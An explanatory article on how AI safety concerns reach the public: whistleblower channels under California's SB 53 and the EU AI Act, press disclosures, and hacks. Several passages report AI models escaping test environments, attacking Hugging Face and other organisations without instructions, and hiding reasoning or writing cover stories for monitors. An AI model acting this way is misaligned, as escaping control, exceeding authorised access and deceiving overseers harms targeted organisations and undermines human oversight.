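# Public disclosure of AI safety information outside formal reporting channels

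## Formal reporting channels for AI safety concerns and how they fail

Companies that develop AI hold most of the evidence about whether their systems are safe. Their staff run the tests, see the models misbehave and know which objections managers overruled before a release. Companies and legislators have therefore created *formal channels*, which are routes for reporting safety concerns inside a company or to a public authority.

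*Public disclosure* means making information available outside those routes, to the press, the public or others who are not official recipients of reports. A *leak* is a disclosure of confidential information by someone who had access to it but no permission to share it. In a *hack*, someone obtains information by entering a computer system without authorisation. In an *inadvertent exposure*, the owner leaves confidential material open to outsiders by mistake.

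Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology from a staff discussion forum. Executives told employees and the board, but not the public or the FBI. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, in July 2024, when two people described it anonymously to The New York Times. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran the Times report, as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

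The safety information at stake is of several kinds:

- incident records, such as accounts of break-ins or of a model acting outside its instructions;
- test results, including those that a company obtained before a release and did not publish;
- internal policies, for example on how closely staff must monitor a model under test;
- model designs, from training methods down to the weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves;
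- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that would let an intruder into a product or into the company itself.

The effects of publishing AI safety information depend on what is disclosed. Publishing a test result can warn users with little harm to anyone but the company, whereas publishing an unrepaired vulnerability helps attackers as much as anyone else.

### From the manager to the regulator

An engineer who thinks her company tests its newest model with too little monitoring might tell her manager. The manager may fix the problem, persuade her that she is wrong, escalate the concern, or do nothing. Most concerns are presumably settled or dropped at this stage, leaving no trace that an outsider could find.

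An employee who works in California for one of the largest developers may also have an anonymous channel. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. They must run "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from employees who believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report the status of the investigation and what it has done in response. The Act does not explain how to send these updates to someone who reported anonymously, so each developer has to devise a method.

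This process is required only for *covered employees*, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who works on test monitoring would very likely qualify, but a marketing colleague who overheard the same facts probably would not.

By law, the developer must then share reports like hers, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. This is better than a hotline whose reports go no further than a lawyer, though a report filed just after one quarterly update could take almost three months to reach the officers and directors. She can also write to the board directly, as employees of OpenAI and Microsoft have done.

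Outside the company, California's SB 53 lets an employee report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and it forbids *retaliation*, meaning dismissal or other harm done to a person because of a disclosure. A legal rule like this, which covers certain disclosures to certain recipients, is a *whistleblower protection*. The state's Office of Emergency Services separately accepts reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither the Attorney General nor the Office has a deadline for answering individuals who write to them.

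At the end of November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool for insiders. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, says these people include contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, and lists the deadlines for the Office's responses. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the reporter within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case, and gives feedback on what it did within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

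Those terms are reasonable for an ordinary regulatory complaint, but slow for an engineer who is worried about a launch next month. She may not hear what the Office did until after the launch, although the timetable allows the Office to act sooner. Members of the public have a separate complaint tool, and the European Commission requires them to give a name and contact details.

### People without a channel

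Not everyone who sees a danger has access to the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires, because the law exempts developers below a revenue threshold from running one. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only one company, OpenAI, that exceeded both the computing and revenue thresholds based on public information. The number has probably grown since then as training runs have become larger.

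Contractors are a larger omission. The Act covers only employees, but AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). A contractor who finds something alarming can tell the manager who hired him, but that manager can decline to renew his contract. *External evaluators*, independent organisations that a developer allows to test its models, have no protection either.

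This exclusion was deliberate. The San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that early drafts included contractors and board members. An expert panel commissioned by the governor had recommended including contractors. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed both groups. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that if too many people qualify for protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which also wanted to protect their trade secrets. This argument may justify limiting protection for reports to outsiders, but it gives little reason to deny contractors the internal channel, since reports made there stay inside the company.

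Some employers may not want their staff to be asked about whistleblower channels at all. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that one AI company had sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders. AIWI had been asking the company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblower channels. The account comes from AIWI, which did not name the company in the passage Transformer quoted.

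A reporting channel also fails when people do not know about it or are afraid to use it. For its 2025 campaign appeal *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI drew on interviews with current and former insiders at frontier developers, and reported that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's system. One of them wrote of the company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would make their working lives harder. Because a campaigning organisation conducted these interviews with people willing to talk to it, they cannot show how common the distrust is. No reliable estimate exists yet, but AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with screening questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and has promised to report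 the results.

Employees could reasonably distrust the internal channel. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, especially where only a small group of covered employees has access, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but the Act's protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. An employee could therefore use the channel as the law intends, be identified, and not be covered by this protection.

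### Dangers below the legal threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

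Each element of the definition leaves something out:

- A danger to 50 people or fewer does not count unless the property damage passes $1 billion. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with whistleblower law in New York, which covers significant harm to a single person.
- Harm spread over many separate incidents does not count, even if the total runs to hundreds of deaths.
- A cyberattack or theft that a person directs a model to carry out does not count, however large it is.
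- Harm of any other type, such as dangerous medical advice or sexualised images, does not count at any scale.
- Lawful activity of the federal government does not count, nor does a risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) calls the threshold arbitrary and hard to prove, and predicts that companies will litigate over every qualification in it. Proof is especially difficult for AI risks because they are new and no one has good statistics on them. An engineer may be confident that a model is poorly contained but have no idea whether the worst plausible outcome would injure thirty people or three thousand.

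The Act does, however, protect covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that employees are protected only if the problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe, and its comparison table wrongly marks warnings before harm as unprotected. The Act's list of critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm, determines which employees are covered and what developers must report to the state, but it does not limit what a covered employee may report. Covered employees may also report a violation of the Act at any scale of danger. For example, if a large developer publishes a safety framework that promises close monitoring of its tests and then does not monitor them, an employee may report the broken promise even if no one could show a threat to 51 lives.

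Nobody could have reported the psychological harm to ChatGPT users as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people it affected. Harm that builds up in separate conversations is not a single incident, and it involves no weapon, autonomous crime or escape from control. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had studied heavy users of the chatbot together. In a New York Times account posted on the Media Lab's site, safety researchers said the work led to the idea of prompting people in marathon sessions to take a break. Some at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed. OpenAI took it up months later, after reports of how severely some users had suffered.

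The incident-reporting rules in SB 53 would not have covered the 2023 break-in at OpenAI. They require a developer to report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

### Authorities that cannot act and reports that go unanswered

Suppose the danger does pass the threshold, and the engineer brings the Attorney General good evidence of a catastrophic risk but no evidence of a broken law. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General then has no clear mandate to intervene. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. California can receive the warning and pass it on to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but it is much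 less clear that anyone who receives it could order the company to stop.

The European tool's timetable has a milder version of the same problem. The fourteen-day notice exists because some reports will concern matters outside the AI Office's competence. An insider who learns that hers is one of them has lost about three weeks and has to find the right authority herself.

Reporting channels can also fail when the recipient has full power to act but does not respond. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a September 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, describes how researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, found a flaw in an OpenAI product that would have exposed a ChatGPT user's entire private chat logs on a compromised device. They submitted it to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays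 outsiders for reporting flaws. Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, said the report languished until he directly contacted friends at OpenAI and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. The company then fixed the flaw and paid the group $500.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. His statement and Wardle's story can both be true if response time is measured from when the right engineers see a report, rather than from when the researcher sends it. A researcher without friends at the company might still be waiting for it to act.

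Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so it can lawfully ignore a report from a member of the public.

### Answers that change nothing

The most serious recent case comes from the same New York Times investigation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say they worried that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company added no security protocols. The attack on Hugging Face was one of about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to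 breach organisations, including US government websites, or otherwise acted without instructions.

Pusateri replied that OpenAI was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. His reply, as reported, did not address the two emails.

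The evidence for the exchange is fairly good because the reporters saw messages, although the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. The evidence that heeding the warning would have prevented the attack is weaker. Better monitoring might have caught the agents early or might have missed them. OpenAI itself disclosed in September 2026 that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet. Nobody outside the company knows how many other warnings those executives received that year, or how many of the problems they were warned about never happened. The reason the company gave does count against it, because a release schedule does not address the claim that monitoring is inadequate.

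SB 53 might have helped the two. Test monitoring is the kind of work that makes someone a covered employee, and an autonomous cyberattack is the kind of conduct the Act describes. They would still have needed reasonable cause to foresee harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, unless they could point to a broken promise in OpenAI's published framework. The quarterly rule would have put an anonymous report before the directors. That might have mattered more than any legal protection, because the emails had gone to the executives responsible for the schedule.

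In an earlier case, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones tried almost every available channel. He began testing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, in November 2023 and found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that he took his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the product. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that he told CNBC he warned the company in December and it refused to withdraw the tool. In January 2024 he posted his concerns on LinkedIn, removed the post when Microsoft's legal team asked him to, and wrote to US senators. He met Senate staff in February.

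On 6 March he sent letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. This time he published the FTC letter himself. ABC 17 News' *Microsoft employee* quotes an example from it in which the tool, given the prompt "car accident", tended to add a sexually objectified woman to some of the pictures. The FTC confirmed to the Associated Press that it had the letter and declined further comment (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated his effort (O'Brien, *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*).

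Jones had a channel for his concerns at every step, and people received what he sent. He asked Microsoft to remove the product until it had better safeguards, and the company decided against it. CNBC repeated his tests with similar results, so Microsoft is very unlikely to have thought that he made up the pictures. The dispute was over whether the pictures justified taking the product off the market, and an employer may lawfully decide that they do not.

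### Telling a failed channel from a rejected concern

A reporting channel has worked if someone with the power to act received the concern, examined it and gave reasons that address the danger, even if they rejected the concern. Employees are sometimes wrong, or misjudge how serious a real flaw is, and a company that acted on every warning would release nothing. By this standard, the sceptics seem to have rejected the ChatGPT study on its merits, since they criticised its size and design, although later events suggest that they judged badly. The reply to the two OpenAI employees looks like a failure of the channel.

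In most cases it is harder to tell whether a formal channel failed. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. A spokeswoman later told The New York Times that OpenAI appreciated his concerns but disagreed with how he described its security, and that it had dealt with a 2023 break-in and told the board about it before he joined. The documents that would show whether OpenAI took the danger seriously enough, such as board minutes or a security review from that year, are confidential.

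His memo was one of many such warnings. In late 2026, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had complained to leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. NDTV published the Reuters report as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. One worry was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. One source said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

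That reassignment could mean that the employees had been right and that nobody listened until agents attacked Hugging Face. It could also mean that the facts had changed, since AI agents can now search through a repository whose complexity may once have deterred intruders. Accepting the risk might have been defensible in 2022 but reckless by 2026, and a reader of the Reuters report can't tell which executives reasoned this way.

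The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. AIWI reviewed six named whistleblowers and found that each tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed. Such cases leave out employees who had no reason to call a reporter because their manager fixed the problem, as well as those who gave up silently. They therefore don't show that internal channels always fail or that going outside always works.

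Confidentiality makes reporting channels safe to use, but it also hides their results from the public. Under SB 53, the monthly updates go to the person who reported and the quarterly ones to officers and directors. Employee reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law because releasing them could endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised and aggregated summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary will not include reports that employees make only through their company's own channel.

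## How insiders pass information to journalists and the public

An engineer whose company has not acted on her warnings can take them to a reporter. Before a story is published, she and the newsroom each make decisions that affect how much the public learns and how easily her employer can identify her as the source.

### Advice before any disclosure

A reporter's job is to inform readers, so an insider who wants advice about her own position has to get it elsewhere. In a guide to European whistleblowing law, Koivula and Koch recommend getting legal advice before disclosing anything, writing a dated timeline of the events and any attempts to raise them internally, and keeping to facts rather than opinions. The guide also describes Third Opinion, a service for people who aren't sure they have found a problem. It is one of the services offered by AIWI, which Koch founded.

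The engineer sends Third Opinion an anonymous question about her concern, leaving out anything confidential. AIWI and the engineer then put together a panel of experts, who tell her through an anonymous exchange whether there might be cause for concern. She could ask, for example, whether it is normal to test a model with strong hacking skills without anyone watching live. Outside experts could answer that well, but they could say much less about whether her company's model is dangerous, because that depends on the test results she has to leave out.

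Psst, another support organisation, runs an encrypted store called the Safe. An insider can deposit information there and request free legal advice, or ask Psst to contact her only if other people raise similar concerns. If others do, the company will find it harder to single out one source, and several independent accounts are better evidence than one. But if nobody else comes forward, her information stays in the Safe while the launch goes ahead. Depositing a confidential file may also breach her contract, because her employer would regard Psst as an outsider.

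The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, has written a guide for tech workers in Ireland. Whistleblower Aid, an American nonprofit, provides whistleblowers with lawyers. Its best-known client is Frances Haugen, who took internal research from Facebook in 2021 and gave it to regulators and the press. The law generally protects the confidentiality of a client's conversations with a lawyer, but it may not protect conversations with a support group.

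Koivula and Koch give no figures for how many AI insiders have used these services or what came of it.

### In the newsroom

If the engineer approaches a reporter, the two first agree on terms. Anonymity usually means that the reporter knows who she is and promises not to reveal it. The New York Times printed a note on its policy with the report by Frenkel and colleagues on security at OpenAI. According to the note, information from an anonymous source must be newsworthy and credible and give readers "genuine insight".

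The source and the journalist also agree on how the story will describe her. If it called her "an engineer who tests models at OpenAI," readers would understand why she is in a position to know, but OpenAI would also know where to look for her. Calling her "a person familiar with the matter" would protect her better but give readers almost no information about her.

She then talks to the reporter, shows her material or hands over a copy, and the newsroom checks what it can. Before publishing, reporters put their findings to the company and ask for comment. The company can correct mistakes, and its answer may itself be evidence if it confirms that a document is genuine, which the newsroom might not have been able to establish alone. But the request also warns the company, so managers can start looking for the source, prepare a defence or fix the problem before the story is published.

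Once the story is out, the company may announce changes, and legislators may write letters or call hearings. There is good reason to credit the story when a company changes the particular thing reporters asked about soon after they asked, but little reason when a politician repeats a demand he was already making.

What the public gets, and what the source risks, depends on the form that the disclosure takes:

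| Form of disclosure | What the public receives | What the source risks |
|---|---|---|
| Documents handed over | Exact wording, and sometimes the names or roles of those who approved it | A search for everyone who had access to the file, and legal claims over the copy |
| Documents shown but not published | A reporter's summary, perhaps with short quotations | Recognition by anyone who took part in the original exchange |
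| Anonymous testimony | Recollections and opinions, with little on how the source knows | Suspicion, especially if few people knew the details |
| Named statement without confidential details | Opinions from someone whose job and interests readers can check | Lost pay, damaged job prospects and public attack |

Insiders can be fired for passing information through any channel, not just to the press. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. According to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), the company reportedly suspected them of sharing the information with outside evaluators.

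### Documents handed over: Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* revealed parts of an internal Meta rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules covered Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the reporter, Jeff Horwitz, they allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, to generate false medical information and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

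The list of who approved the rules shows why having the document mattered. If an anonymous employee had only described the rules, Meta could have replied that the employee had misunderstood a draft or was passing off one team's notes as company policy. Meta could no longer make either claim once it had confirmed that the document was authentic.

The rulebook ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. It was good evidence of what Meta was prepared to let its products do, but not of how often a chatbot had flirted with a child. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who described the document as a leaked copy, found Meta's decision to keep it confidential understandable but frustrating, because such documents are some of the best available descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.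 Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how tech companies regulate speech, told Reuters that there is a difference between a platform letting a user post troubling content and producing the content itself. Meta's staff had approved the rules under which its chatbots would have produced this material.

Meta said that it removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. This is strong evidence that the leak caused the change, because Meta itself gave that order of events and removed the passages within two weeks of the questions. Meta also removed them before Reuters published its story, so the reporter's questions were enough to prompt the change without public outcry.

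The story led directly to the first response in the Senate. On 15 August, the day after the story appeared, the Republican senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry into Meta over the rules.

The leak's effect on later events is harder to judge. At a Senate hearing on chatbots in September 2025, Hawley challenged technology companies to defend their products under oath, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025). But one of the witnesses was Matthew Raine, whose teenage son had died by suicide after long conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which Meta's rules did not govern. Senators would have had reason to hold the hearing without the leak.

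*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that both companies later responded to criticism with new rules for teenagers' use of chatbots. The leak may have led Meta to adopt its rules, but it does not explain why OpenAI made similar changes.

### Documents shown but not published: the OpenAI emails

The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees' warnings were ignored. Its reporters had seen the emails but did not publish them, so readers cannot tell how specific the warnings were or what else the executives wrote back. The executives who answered presumably know who sent the emails, so anonymity protects the two employees less from their own managers than from strangers and future employers.

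The report also drew on messages from a dispute between OpenAI and Hacktron, a security company. Hacktron researchers said they had told OpenAI in July 2026 that they had found a way to break into its systems. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to copies that Frenkel and colleagues saw. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron discussed the exchange under his own name, so readers can take into account that his company gains from finding such flaws, but they can't make a similar allowance for the two employees because they know nothing about them.

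The day before the report appeared, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so the published report can't have caused that decision. The reporters' questions might have reached the company earlier, but OpenAI said the reason was security concerns raised by its own researchers.

### Anonymous testimony: Axios on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report that relied mainly on anonymous testimony. It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to use future models only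 inside the companies.

The most serious claims concern tests. The sources said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, and how well they can do this is part of the model's *monitorability*. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

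A company cannot easily dismiss two dozen sources as one resentful employee. The number would be stronger evidence if Axios had said how many of them worked at each company and how many had seen the tests. A person can know about an internal debate without having seen a model deceive anyone, and several sources may have heard about the same test from the same colleague. Some of those who described the debates did not work at either company.

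The report is therefore better evidence about what employees think than about what the models did. Employees who say that they and their colleagues fear a release are well placed to know. The claim about cover stories needs test records to support it, and the report cites none. Its main quotation from a researcher is a prediction that future models, if they become smarter than people, "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

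Anthropic's alignment lead had already voiced some of the worry in public, writing on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The companies did not dispute the account of the tests in the parts of their replies that Axios printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security.

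Employees also told Axios they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report contains no response from executives to that allegation. Anthropic's statement that it might hold back "even when it costs us" comes close to a response, though it describes what the company might do rather than what it has given up.

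Readers would have difficulty identifying the sources. Axios calls the person it quotes "one researcher" and does not name their employer. This also prevents anyone outside Axios from judging whether the researcher had access to the models in question.

Democratic politicians responded quickly. According to IBTimes UK, Representative Greg Casar of Texas urged his party to prioritize oversight of AI laboratories, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year. The report prompted at least Casar's statement, since he said the public deserved to hear directly from "these employees who are sounding the alarm".

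Rep. Casar had already wanted hearings for months. By August 2026, his office had published a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson asking for AI executives to answer questions under oath and for independent experts to appear. The Axios report seems to have led him to add employees to the list of people he wanted to hear from, which is a small but real effect.

In premarket trading that day, Anthropic's shares also fell below their initial public offering price for the first time. IBTimes UK mentions this separately and does not say that the report caused it. The timing alone does not show that investors were reacting to Axios.

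### A named statement: Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, went directly to the public on Tuesday 8 September 2026, when he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He also spoke to The Wall Street Journal, which IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* credits with breaking the story.

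Coxon's thread contains opinions and general descriptions of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper article that translates the thread at length, includes no test result, internal document or undisclosed incident. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how large the risks were. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but raced anyway because they expected nobody else to behave responsibly. He also said that executives and senior researchers were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary pause on making models more capable.

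Leaving out confidential details gives an employer much less to sue over, but it does not remove every legal risk, since some departing employees have signed promises not to criticise the company, as OpenAI's exit agreements once required. Coxon also gave up his equity. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before their shares vest. IBTimes Australia reports that he was at OpenAI until July 2026, which would make his time at Anthropic even shorter.

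He still held shares in OpenAI, so he was attacking a company whose success would make him richer. This is some evidence that he was sincere, but it is less convincing to sceptics who think talk of extinction makes AI products look more powerful, and so more valuable.

Because Coxon used his name, reporters could ask him what he had seen. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that under pressure to race, "you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore evidence that a well-informed researcher thought the race itself irresponsible, not that Anthropic had skipped a particular safety check.

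His claim about what other insiders believe has better support, because two of them backed it by name while still employed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but said that current models pose relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tends to grow with seniority. These statements show that the fear is real among some senior staff, but neither they nor resignations can establish whether it is justified.

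Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on television that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that the resignation had brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto the same bill. That is the newspaper's own interpretation, and Cruz and Senator Bernie Sanders had already been working on separate AI legislation. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill that already existed. There is good evidence that Coxon drew attention to these efforts, but little evidence that he started them.

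Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) agreed that development needed to slow down. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes this as following Coxon's warnings, which is chronologically correct, but the executives had other reasons. Over the summer, their models had broken out of test environments, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some evaluations before Coxon resigned. Coxon wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on the pace of development. His post may have affected when the executives spoke, and perhaps how strongly, but none of their known statements establishes that it changed their minds.

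On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Asked about a proposed "kill switch" to shut down rogue systems, he said it might help in the short term but would probably not be enough to ensure safety in the long run.

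Anonymous sources could not have taken part in a public hearing like this one, where council members also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Menin asked the companies' representatives for a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as a 20% one. KSAT reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

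*New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported on the hearing and the bills under discussion ten days before Coxon testified, so his testimony did not lead to either. The companies agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. When the New York City Council announced their appearance on 28 September, its headline mentioned "recent incident reports" but not Coxon. His resignation may still have helped the bills, since it came more than two weeks before Gioino's article. One bill would give whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers from AI companies after a reported violation. Coxon would probably have earned nothing under it, because his statement did not accuse any company of breaking a law.

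## How outsiders obtain it: hacks, exposed files and extraction from models

Information about AI safety can also reach the public without an insider's help. Outsiders have broken into companies' systems, found files that companies left open, recovered text from a model's answers and traced what AI agents did on other people's websites. Their legal risk depends largely on whether they got past a barrier on someone else's computer.

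### Intrusions at OpenAI and Clearview AI

The hacker who entered OpenAI's messaging system in early 2023 apparently published nothing, and the break-in became public only when The New York Times reported it. Executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not notify law enforcement for the same reason, according to Paganini's *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (2024).

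A breach at an AI company can matter to people outside it even if no customer data is stolen. This hacker saw staff discussing how OpenAI's technology was designed. The Times reported that executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. If one person working alone could get this access, an intelligence service presumably could too.

Spies try to hide what they have obtained, so the public learns nothing from espionage unless someone else exposes it. The Free Press Journal reports that authorities arrested a Saudi national in 2026 for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Even if the allegation is true, the public has learned only that someone was listening, not what was said in the rooms.

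Clearview AI sells a tool that matches a photograph of a face against billions of images, many scraped from social media. In February 2020 it told its customers that someone had gained unauthorised access to its client list and to the number of accounts they had set up and searches they had run, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI announces intruder stole entire client list*. Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, told Business Insider that nobody had hacked the company's servers and that a "flaw" had let someone see the list.

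Within days, BuzzFeed News reported on documents that named thousands of organisations as Clearview's clients, including the main US immigration enforcement agency, the retailers Best Buy and Macy's, and a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates. Clearview marketed its tool to police, but the documents indicated that the tool had spread much further. BuzzFeed News wrote that the company had "shared or sold" the technology, so being named in the documents does not prove that an organisation paid for it or used it often.

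Accounts of where BuzzFeed News got the documents conflict. Fortune (2020) treated BuzzFeed's list as the stolen one, and the ACLU (2020) said the list had reportedly come through a security flaw. Input wrote that a Clearview employee who feared retribution had sent the documents. Ekeland called them "illegally obtained information" and said they contained numerous inaccuracies. The timing suggests that the theft and the story are probably connected, but the documents could have come from a hack, a leak or both.

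### Legal risks for the intruder and the publisher

The main US law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if the intruder acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000. The computer's owner can often sue as well.

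The Act has no exception for people acting in the public interest. Someone who broke into a developer's servers to expose a hidden test result would commit the same offence as a thief. Ekeland's distinction between a hack and a flaw would not help Clearview's intruder much either, unless the flaw had left the list open to anyone who asked.

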